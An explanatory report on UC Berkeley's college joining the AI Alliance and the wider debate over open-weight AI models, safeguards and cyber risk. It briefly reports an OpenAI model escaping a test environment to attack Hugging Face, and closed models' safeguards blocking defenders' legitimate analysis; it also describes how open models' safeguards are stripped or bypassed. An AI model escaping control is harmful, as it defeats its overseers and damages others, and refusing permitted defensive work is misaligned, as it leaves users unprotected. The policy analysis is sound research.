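# UC Berkeley as a founding member of the AI Alliance

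## What the AI Alliance is and what Berkeley joined

The AI Alliance is an international coalition of companies, universities, research institutes and nonprofit organisations that promotes the open development of artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023. The list of participants they published that day included one part of the University of California, Berkeley: its College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (CDSS). The coalition has since grown to about 200 organisations, and since 2025 it has operated through two nonprofits.

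"Open" has several meanings in AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through the developer's own service, as OpenAI did with the models behind ChatGPT. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. In the stricter sense, open-source AI is AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share, with enough information to do so. Developers often call a model open source when only the weights are open, and critics have accused Meta of doing this with its Llama models.

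The Alliance started without its own definition of "open". On launch day Lazzaro (2023), in *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*, asked IBM's vice president of AI research, Sriram Raghavan, what the group meant by the word. Raghavan declined to take a position and proposed a working group, which might sort models into levels of openness. By March 2024 the AI Alliance (2024) was telling a NASA workshop that openness in models had four elements: the data processing pipelines, the weights, the tooling around the models, and best practices. The list did not include training data itself, although open data was part of the coalition's programme by then.

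### The launch

In the launch announcement, the AI Alliance claimed "over 50 Founding Members and Collaborators". The published list has 57 names, including IBM and Meta. The others include chip makers (AMD, Intel, Cerebras), AI start-ups such as Hugging Face and Stability AI, older computing firms such as Dell and Oracle, public bodies such as NASA, CERN and the US National Science Foundation, and eighteen universities.

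OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on the list of members. Lazzaro linked their absence to the closed approach all three had taken. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, saw the alliance as an apparent attempt to challenge the dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, then head of IBM's research lab, complained to Weiss that the past year's conversation about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". He answered "You know who" when asked which ones he meant.

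IBM and Meta gave the coalition six objectives. One is to make AI safer by developing benchmarks, evaluation standards and tools for responsible use, and by assembling a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools. Another is to advance open foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, including multilingual, multimodal and scientific ones. A third concerns the software that AI accelerator chips need. A fourth covers skills and exploratory research, with a role for students and academics. The fifth, on policy, is to produce educational material for the public and policymakers, including on "precision regulation", IBM's phrase for rules that govern particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The sixth is to launch initiatives that encourage open development "in safe and beneficial ways" and to hold events where members can show their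 work.

One of the six objectives is therefore mainly about safety, and some of the others mention it in a word or phrase. The preamble mentions finding and mitigating risks before a product is released, but none of the objectives requires members to test a model before releasing its weights or describes a case in which they should withhold them. The University of Notre Dame's announcement came closer, listing evaluation standards for open model releases as a separate task. IBM's Anthony Annunziata, who later chaired the Alliance, mentioned a similar task to Shein (2023), in *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*. Joining also did not commit members to openness. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that the shared tools would help everyone "whether models are shared openly or not".

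### Berkeley's entry

The headline of the launch announcement names "University of California Berkeley" among the participants, but the list beneath it names the "UC Berkeley College of Computing, Data Science, and Society". The list is the better guide to which part of Berkeley joined. Notre Dame also named the college as its partner in the coalition at the time, and Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (2023) listed the college too.

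Berkeley is the only one of the eighteen universities listed through a college. The others are listed as whole institutions, even when the person speaking for them ran only one part. Yale's statement, for example, came from its dean of engineering, and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay's came from the head of its computer science department. On the published record, a college joined, but the Berkeley campus as a whole and the wider University of California did not. This difference shouldn't be given much weight, since the listing may only reflect who answered IBM's email.

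The university's membership is also separate from what individual professors do. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist, praised open-source models to Shein on launch day, but he spoke as co-founder and executive chairman of Anyscale, which is listed separately.

In a one-sentence statement for the college, Dean Jennifer Chayes said that open innovation "levels the playing field" so that everyone can share in the benefits of generative AI. Her argument was about access, and she did not mention safety or the Alliance.

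Seventeen of the eighteen universities supplied a statement (ETH Zurich had none of its own), and all but Berkeley, Keio, Tokyo and IIT Bombay mentioned safety, ethics, trust or responsibility in theirs. Often the mention was only a stock adjective or two, as when the University of Illinois promised "safe, responsible AI progress". A few went further. Notre Dame's president, the Rev. John Jenkins, said that AI could both serve the common good and undermine it. Adam Klivans of the University of Texas at Austin spoke of safeguarding against AI's dangers while advancing its capabilities, and Yale's engineering dean wanted to help formulate policy and standards for safe and explainable AI.

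One sentence in a press release is weak evidence of what a college thinks about risk, and Chayes may simply have kept her statement short. The sentence matters a little more because CDSS seems to have published nothing else about joining. Dartmouth (2023) published its own announcement, with a paragraph on its research into AI in health care, and Notre Dame linked its membership to its existing work on technology ethics. No similar statement from Berkeley, agreement between the college and the Alliance, or record of a fee has come to light.

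### What founding membership meant

At launch, the AI Alliance made little distinction between founding members and collaborators. The launch headline refers to "Founding Members and Collaborators", and the list below it does not separate the two. Dartmouth, Imperial College London and Rensselaer all described themselves as founding members. The National Science Foundation said only that it would partner with the Alliance through a national scheme for sharing research computing, which sounds more like collaboration. The list does not show which category Berkeley's College of Computing, Data Science, and Society (CDSS) belonged to, but it is reasonable to call it a founding member in the loose sense that other participants used.

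The term "founding member" was used loosely. The University at Buffalo was one of 28 organisations that joined in February 2024, two months after the launch, but the director of its AI institute, Jinjun Xiong, called it "a founding member" in the university's *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024).

The organisers were still deciding members' obligations to one another. Gil told Weiss that governance remained unsettled and might lead to an external nonprofit. In January 2024 Dartmouth's provost, David Kotz, asked, "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?" He was speaking to the college's student newspaper, The Dartmouth, for *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth’s entry into AI Alliance*, and described the early work as an effort to make the partnership more formal. If Dartmouth had no settled terms a month after joining, Berkeley's college probably had none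 either.

The same article gives the best account of how a university came to be on the list. An IBM open-source science director who had once done research at Dartmouth approached George Cybenko, an engineering professor there, and the administration reviewed and accepted the invitation. Cybenko explained the appeal by saying that university researchers "cannot compete" with companies because AI research now requires such large resources, while companies may lack the people. Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million to universities for AI research over the next five years. It is unknown whether CDSS joined by a similar route or with similar hopes.

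By January 2026 the AI Alliance had clearer membership terms. It charged nothing to join its research and education body, but expected each member to contribute time, talent or other assets to at least one working group or project. Commercial organisations paid between $1,250 and $75,000 a year to belong to its industry association. These terms don't establish what Berkeley's college agreed to in 2023, when neither body existed.

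### From a list to two nonprofits

In February 2024 the AI Alliance set up its first two working groups. The group on safety and trust tooling was to publish guidance, improve the tools that check models for problems such as leaks of sensitive data, and establish a definitive set of benchmarks. The policy advocacy group was to bring engineers and policymakers together and represent developers who depend on open source. Within about a month the Alliance had six areas of work, roughly matching its six launch objectives. Members could choose projects "based solely on their interest and priorities", so a listed member might be very active or not active at all.

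On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025), which by then had more than 180 member organisations, announced that it had incorporated as two nonprofits. One is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charitable, scientific or educational bodies, and runs research, open-source projects and teaching. The other is a 501(c)(6), a trade association, which has more freedom to lobby. Annunziata was to co-chair both boards with a Meta representative, whom the Alliance did not name. The 501(c)(3)'s board also had a seat for ETH Zurich, the only university with one. A steering committee from 20 member organisations continued to oversee the projects.

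Meta's board seats seem to have stayed empty. In early April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta on both boards and beside ETH Zurich on one. By June the AI Alliance had removed those placeholders. In August the page listed Annunziata as chairman of the research body and nobody from Meta. It also listed a new director, Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who had left Meta to co-found a start-up called AMI Labs. By late November the page no longer listed Annunziata. It had no IBM or Meta representative on the research body's board and named nobody on the association's board.

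That is a considerable change for a coalition the two companies founded, but neither has left. In July 2026 the AI Alliance still listed both as members, and one of the people running its programmes works at IBM Research in Zurich. Berkeley has no seat on any of these versions of the boards. Two directors have personal ties to the university, but both sit as heads of companies. Jose Plehn once taught accounting at its business school, and Christopher Nguyen earned an undergraduate degree there.

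The association has become openly political. On its July 2026 page, it warned of "a major threat" that regulation could block open-source models, and promised a campaign aimed at Congress, the administration and federal agencies. Companies that pay to join the association automatically become members of the research community. Members of the research community don't automatically join the association, so a university can belong to the community without paying for the lobbying.

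Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance* reports that the coalition had 205 organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 open projects in mid-2026. In late November, the research body's application for recognition as a tax-exempt charity was still pending, according to the small print on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page.

### Project Tapestry

The largest project is Tapestry, which the AI Alliance launched in April 2026 with LeCun as chief science advisor. It starts from the complaint that people all over the world can download open-weight models, but a few companies still choose the training data, design and objectives. In LeCun's words, "open weights alone do not make pretraining participatory". Tapestry's organisers want many institutions to train one open base model together, and each to own whatever it builds on top.

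The project uses federated training. Each participating site trains the shared model on its own computers without moving its data. The site then sends out its updated weights, the project's core merges them with updates from other sites, and every participant receives the improved base model. A country, company or university can then make what the organisers call a sovereign derivative, a version of the base model that it adapts to its own language, laws or industry and fully controls.

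The first trial finished on 1 September 2026, with four sites across India, Australia and the United States exchanging weights but no training data. The AI Alliance describes three problems on its *Project Tapestry* page. With the total amount of training held constant, halving the number of merges between sites made the outcome about a third worse. Unequal hardware also caused trouble, because the Indian site had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Further training on culturally grounded data changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use, which is the most awkward result for a project that promises culturally adapted models.

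These were proofs of concept, far from the stated goal of a model that outperforms any other. The organisers planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier-scale model no earlier than summer 2027, if they could find the computing power, data and money. The consortium so far includes India's BharatGen, Monash University, Stony Brook University, Flower Labs and Nguyen's company Aitomatic. Berkeley is not among these members or the three organisations joining for the second round.

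## The case for open models, and whose interests it serves

On launch day, IBM's Sriram Raghavan told Lazzaro that open technology, open benchmarks and open exchange of data were the right way to advance AI and spread its benefits. There are several arguments for that claim, and some have better evidence than others. They concern inspection by outsiders, university research, the concentration of power, and the freedom to adapt a model or change supplier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, have given some of the fullest recent versions.

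### Inspection by outsiders

People who test a closed model usually see only its answers, and the developer can alter the model or cut off their access during testing. Testers who have the weights can run the same version as often as they like, study its internal calculations, and retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive. In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg draws on the history of open-source software to argue that widely used open-source systems are more secure because more people can find flaws, fix them and upgrade to the latest version.

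The comparison with software is limited, because a programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Testers have to rely on experiments instead. Inspection makes models safer only if enough skilled people test them and the developer acts on what they find, and even then a fix helps only the users who replace their old copy.

Muse Spark Open, a large model for coding and other long tasks, is a recent case. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the results show strong safeguards in the categories it measured. Anyone with the right hardware can now check those results. Outside checks are more useful because Meta released the weights before publishing its full evaluation report.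 Still, the fact that people can inspect the model doesn't show that inspection has made it safer.

### Research at universities

University researchers, who can't match companies' resources, can use an open-weight model instead of paying to train one from scratch. They can also run experiments that a question-and-answer service doesn't allow, such as disabling part of the model, tracing how an internal signal affects an answer, or repeating a test years later on exactly the same version. Some safety research depends on this access. For example, researchers can't test whether a safeguard survives further training unless they can train the model themselves.

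The argument depends on open models being similar enough to the best closed ones for findings to carry over, and on labs being able to afford to run them. It also assumes that closed developers won't offer equivalent access. That could change, but a developer that grants access by contract still chooses who gets it.

Recent evidence on cost is encouraging. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta reports running it on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Many university departments could afford those computers, though retraining such a model takes far more computing power than running it.

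Meta also calls open releases "part of how safety work advances across the field", but gives no example in its announcement. The AI Alliance's Tapestry trial is one. Its participants retrained a model at several sites and merged the weights, which they could not have done through a closed service. Their disappointing result with culturally grounded training is useful to anyone who hopes to shape a model's values with extra data.

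### Power beyond a few firms

Dean Chayes's remark that open innovation levels the playing field is a version of this argument. Zuckerberg takes the argument much further. In Meta's essay, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, which would give that person an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everybody had one, he argues, courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons the same way about cybersecurity and business, and concludes that safety comes from distributing AI so widely that people with competing interests keep one another in check.

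For this to work, defenders have to gain at least as much as attackers from a tool that both can use. People also need control of the technology, not just access to it, and Zuckerberg's essay tends not to distinguish the two. He mostly promises a personal agent that Meta provides, free or cheaply, to billions of people. They would have access, but Meta would still choose the model and set the terms. Open weights give users more control, so the argument supports releasing weights better than it supports Meta's main product.

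The best recent numbers come from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports its estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but bring in only about 4% of the money. The article does not explain how Mozilla measured "work".

If both figures are right, closed models earn about twelve times as much as open ones for the same amount of use. Users of open models get a bargain, but closed developers collect nearly all the revenue that could pay for the next generation of models. Power has therefore spread much less than use has. Some of the gap may also have benign causes, since people who run a model on their own machines pay no one for access, and customers may save closed models for harder jobs.

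The power that American firms lose may also go to foreign labs. Krikorian names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Mistral as the labs releasing open weights near the frontier, and the first three are Chinese. Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable *US* open-weight model, a claim that allows for better ones elsewhere. Krikorian himself warns developers that open models are concentrated in particular regions and providers.

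### Adapting a model and changing supplier

A company that holds a model's weights can retrain it on its own documents, run it where no outsider sees the data, and keep using it after the developer loses interest. It can also move the model from one hosting firm to another. On release day, seven hosting services offered Muse Spark Open.

The favourite example of open-model supporters is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the well-known open models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and used it to repel the attack. OpenAI then revealed that the attacker was one of its own models, which had escaped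 from a test environment.

This is good evidence that a supplier's rules can fail a legitimate user at a bad moment. But it is one case, and the victim's business is open models. Developers of closed models could also solve much of the problem by loosening their safeguards for defenders whose identity they have checked. There is also a risk that a model willing to help defenders would help attackers too.

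Open weights alone may not free users from a supplier. Krikorian argues that control is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can access, remember and do. He compares the situation to that of farmers who owned their tractors while the manufacturer kept control of the software. A business that runs an open model inside a closed harness could lose years of stored context if it leaves. He advises using open harnesses, storing that context in a portable format, and keeping a second model ready. Few small organisations have the staff to do all this, so the freedom to switch benefits users with engineers most.

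### Whose "open"?

Critics of the Alliance's sponsors object that companies can gain goodwill from the word "open" while withholding whatever gives them an advantage. Meta faced this charge before the Alliance existed. Lazzaro quotes a paper from the summer of 2023 that called Meta's description of its Llama 2 model as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest". The researchers argued that Llama 2 failed key conventional criteria for open source.

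Against that background, it looked convenient that the Alliance had no settled view of what "open" meant, as IBM admitted at the launch. Without a definition, nobody can show that a member has fallen short of the Alliance's standard. Lazzaro suspected that Meta was trying to change the ideals of open source instead of meeting them. The lack of a definition may have a more innocent explanation, since AI models have more parts than ordinary software and reasonable people disagree about which ones a developer must publish. But Raghavan had called defining the term the group's first priority, and no formal definition from the Alliance has come to light. The closest is its March 2024 list, which left out training data.

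Raghavan was also frank with Lazzaro about what the sponsors hoped to gain from the other members. He said the coalition represented tens of billions of dollars in research capacity and "millions of students", and that members could together "drive the narrative". Universities such as Berkeley supplied many of those students, along with a reputation for independence that a lobby of companies alone would lack.

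Soon after the launch, the Harvard scholar Wai Chee Dimock pressed the Alliance's members on their own conduct in a Scientific American essay, *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*. Dimock praised the range of institutions, naming Berkeley among them, and proposed that they begin with public education about AI and a public conversation about how much openness the people affected by models need. Dimock wanted openness to cover a model's environmental impact and the labour and creative work behind it, as well as its code. Dimock cited a lawsuit by Kenyan content moderators over pay and conditions at Meta, and an image generator that Meta trained on 1.1 billion Facebook and Instagram photos and announced within a day of the Alliance's launch.

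Some of Dimock's complaints, such as Meta's layoffs and IBM's hiring freeze, have little to do with whether a model is open. The photo example is stronger, because a company could publish every weight of such a model and its users would still have had no say in the use of their pictures. Dimock still thought Llama, which many people could inspect, might turn out to be "the less unsafe" choice given OpenAI's secrecy.

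That concession is close to the best reply to the critics. Weights are useful even when the developer withholds the data. A hospital can adapt a model to its own records without the original training text, and a business can change hosts without it. Researchers lose more, because without the data they can't easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or was trained on it, or trace bad behavior to the documents that caused it.

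The other part of the reply is that Meta and IBM were only two of many members. Lazzaro thought CERN, the Linux Foundation, the National Science Foundation and the universities gave the group some balance. These members may have balanced its discussions, but membership gave them no power over what Meta released.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta's later releases are a fair test of the objection. If the company favoured openness mainly because it was commercially convenient, we would expect it to have become less open once it had models worth selling.

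In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) noted that Meta had leaned more towards opening its frontier models than most of its large rivals. By July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The company then rebuilt its AI work under a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and replaced Llama with the Muse family of models.

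| Model | Date in 2026 | Weights released? | Terms for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | No | Meta's own apps, and a private preview for selected partners |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Yes | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | No | Meta's developer service and coding tool |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Yes | Meta's own licence, with limited commercial terms |

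Meta retreated from open models with its first Muse model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) offered only a "hope to open-source future versions", and Fortune (2026) judged the model even more proprietary than the ones Meta's rivals were selling. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon", which suggests that Meta had stopped releasing them and would keep others closed.

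Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion parameters, came out the same day. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets people use, change and sell the software with few conditions. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta still withheld some of what went into the model, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*, so the old complaint about Llama 2 partly applies to Glimmer.

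Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta also promised in August to open its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks. Meta released Muse Spark Open about nine weeks later. Many developers can use it for free under Meta's own licence, which is less generous than Glimmer's. Three days before that release, Meta launched what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as its most capable models, which are available only through its services. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

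Meta now publishes weights for its second-best models and sells access to its best. Safety and money could each explain this. The most capable model is also the one that could do the most harm in the wrong hands. But Zuckerberg, in his essay, calls even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable", which gives Meta an obvious commercial reason not to hand them its newest weights.

They fit a moderate version of the objection, that Meta is open when openness suits it, but not the harsher claim that the company was never sincere about openness, because Glimmer's terms are better than Llama's were and Muse Spark Open is a substantial model to give away. A Berkeley lab can do real work with Meta's open models, but it has to accept whatever Meta decides to release, and membership of the AI Alliance doesn't change that.

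Zuckerberg's policy requests are another reason to consider the sponsors' interests. He argues that the United States can't lead in open-source AI unless it eases restrictions on training data and protects distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Ars Technica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation. Looser rules would help Meta train all its models, including those it keeps closed.

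### The 2026 campaign for open models

By the summer of 2026 the argument had spread well beyond the AI Alliance. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, began promoting an open letter that urged Washington not to over-restrict open models. The letter suggested that openness might be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security. Krikorian reports that 35 companies signed it, including Microsoft, Palantir, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla itself. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk posted their support.

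Microsoft had looked like one of the AI Alliance's targets when the coalition launched, so its signature shows how far the sides had shifted. The signatories had commercial reasons as well as principled ones. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that run their own models, and Microsoft offers its cloud customers open models, including Muse Spark Open.

Krikorian applies the same suspicion to the closed labs, remarking that the loudest safety arguments came at about the time models became cheap. His own dates weaken this point, because he traces the fight to a warning that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Congress in 2023 but says open models closed much of the performance gap only in the past year. In any case, a company's motive for making an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is right.

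On 27 July Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance. It focuses on security and aims to give defenders open, frontier-level tools that they can trust and control. SiliconANGLE lists IBM and Hugging Face among its founding partners, so the two coalitions overlap. Belonging to the AI Alliance did not make Berkeley's college a member of the new group.

The Open Secure AI Alliance soon faced a similar question about sponsors. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed an industry consortium. By early September, less than six weeks after the launch, Nvidia had moved the group to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The AI Alliance had taken about eighteen months to establish its own nonprofits.

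## The objection that a released model cannot be recalled

Supporters of open models consider it a benefit that suppliers cannot take back a model once someone has downloaded it, but critics point out that this includes models downloaded by criminals.

David Evan Harris raised the objection that a released model cannot be recalled in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, published on 4 December 2023, the day before IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance. Harris teaches at UC Berkeley and used to work on Meta's responsible AI team. He wrote as an individual, not for Berkeley or its college. He does not oppose openness in general. He calls himself a long-time participant in the open-source movement and says his Berkeley students have added about 439,000 words to Wikipedia.

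### What a developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban abusive accounts, limit how much each person generates and fix a weakness for every user at once. Harris argues that releasing the weights removes all of these controls. The developer can't see what people do with a model on their own hardware, and only the hardware limits how much they generate. They can retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, or until it gets better at carrying them out. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the old one from anybody's computer.

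Meta released Llama 2 with a 27-page guide to responsible use. Other people soon made a version without the safety features, called Llama 2 Uncensored, and offered it on Hugging Face. One of Harris's undergraduates installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers to questions about making bombs. Hugging Face took down another model, GPT-4Chan, which its creator had trained to produce hate speech. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,500 times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

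These examples are better evidence of lost control than of serious harm, because a half-coherent answer about bombs may tell someone nothing they couldn't find with a web search. Closed models also fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in its November update that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Harris accepts that people can trick closed models into misbehaving, but argues that the developer can then fix the problem.

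### Harris's remedies

Harris wanted to pause all new open-weight releases until developers met a list of requirements and could build safety features that would cost an attacker nearly as much to remove as a similar model would cost to train from scratch.

He also proposed that developers register models that crossed any one of several thresholds, and that a regulator could block any model that failed its tests. His suggested thresholds included more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in training, a training cost above $100,000, and more than 10 billion parameters. The parameter threshold now looks low, since even Meta's small Muse Glimmer has three times as many, though Harris expected a standards body to keep adjusting the criteria.

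His third main remedy was legal liability for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and negligence. Developers would bear most of it, and companies that host models for download would bear some. State legislators later took up liability for AI harms too, including in California, where Governor Newsom vetoed the frontier safety bill SB 1047 in 2024.

Harris would apply nearly all of these rules to closed models too, though he admits that closed developers could comply much more easily. He also concedes that not every open model is a threat, and he thinks developers should be free to release a model if they can show that nobody could repurpose it to cause harm. To keep a few companies from controlling AI in the meantime, he suggests that governments pay for public infrastructure on which others could build powerful models without publishing the weights.

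### The reply from marginal risk

Most defenders of open models don't deny that release is permanent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls it "irreversible". Its 25 authors include Dawn Song of UC Berkeley and employees of Meta and Hugging Face. They argue that a permanent release does damage only if the model adds to what people could already do. They call this addition marginal risk, and measure it against closed models and older tools such as web search.

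They propose six steps for estimating it. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to governments, and they want flaws that they can exploit.
2. Work out the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as programs that feed software strange inputs until it breaks. They also had a built-in advantage, since an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
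3. List the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw isn't enough to get in.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated this work with an open model. They also doubted that closed developers could reliably catch it, because a request to find a flaw may come from an attacker or from the software's owner.
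5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than an intruder has.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically shift the balance towards attackers.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. This meant that none of the six showed an increase in risk by itself, not that the studies were wrong.

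Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the authors, gave a plainer version in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?*. They cited a simulated exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which people with access to AI models did no better at developing bioweapons than people with only the internet.

The marginal-risk argument is a strong reply to anyone who treats a frightening answer from a chatbot as proof of danger, but it has two weaknesses. An estimate of marginal risk can go out of date, while the release it justified cannot be undone. Small increases in risk can also add up, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. If each developer compares its new model only with the open models already available, each will probably find a small difference, and nobody will be responsible for the total increase.

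Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against the benefits. They didn't intend it as a complete guide to whether a developer should release a model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. They can fix fewer weaknesses if the lag is shorter.

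Open models now trail closed ones by about three months on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on a common index and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used a different method and put the overall lag at about four months in September.

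Raschka's figures don't show open models steadily catching up. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released its largest version in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was later 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

The lag in hacking ability matters more for this objection. AISI tested GLM 5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short security tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The model matched closed models that were four months older on the short tasks and almost seven months older on the long ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai released its next model, GLM 5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it was six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch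 AI. Barry and AISI used different methods, so Barry's result doesn't mean that the lag has grown again.

A gap of a few months between models can mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint British and American tests on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test with 41 known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies more to small, poorly protected organisations than to banks.

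The open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, versus about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

### Whether safeguards last

Harris would allow releases if the safeguards lasted. Developers mostly protect open models by training them to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says that people who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. CAISI (2026), AISI's counterpart in the American government, found GLM 5.2 potentially harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but added that people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards anyway.

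GLM 5.3 is the best recent case, because Z.ai knew the release was risky. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested the model for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this comparison, but government testers found similar problems in other open models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals barely slowed AISI down.

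Most of these figures concern safeguards as the developer shipped them. Deliberate retraining is a harder test, so a safeguard that fails the easier one gives little reassurance that it would survive retraining. These failures don't prove that better safeguards are impossible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the research, calls it unclear how effective safeguards for open models will ultimately be, but predicts that they will resist only some degree of tampering.

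Safeguards can also fail by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that retraining on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. A hospital or business that adapts an open model could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

One alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Another is to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists unlearning as a research priority, along with tests that include deliberate retraining. Filtering the data and unlearning both seem more promising for narrow knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, than for hacking, which uses the same programming skill that customers want.

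### Documented misuse

The clearest harm comes from image generators. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models posed considerable marginal risk, because people had used them to make vast numbers of fake sexual images of real people without their consent. Older tools could also make such images, but someone can retrain an open model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with a closed Microsoft model that people used to make nude images of Taylor Swift. Microsoft quickly fixed its model, but no developer could fix every copy of an open one. Narayanan and Kapoor would still rather act against the sites that spread the images than against the release of models, partly because image generators are now cheap to train and run.

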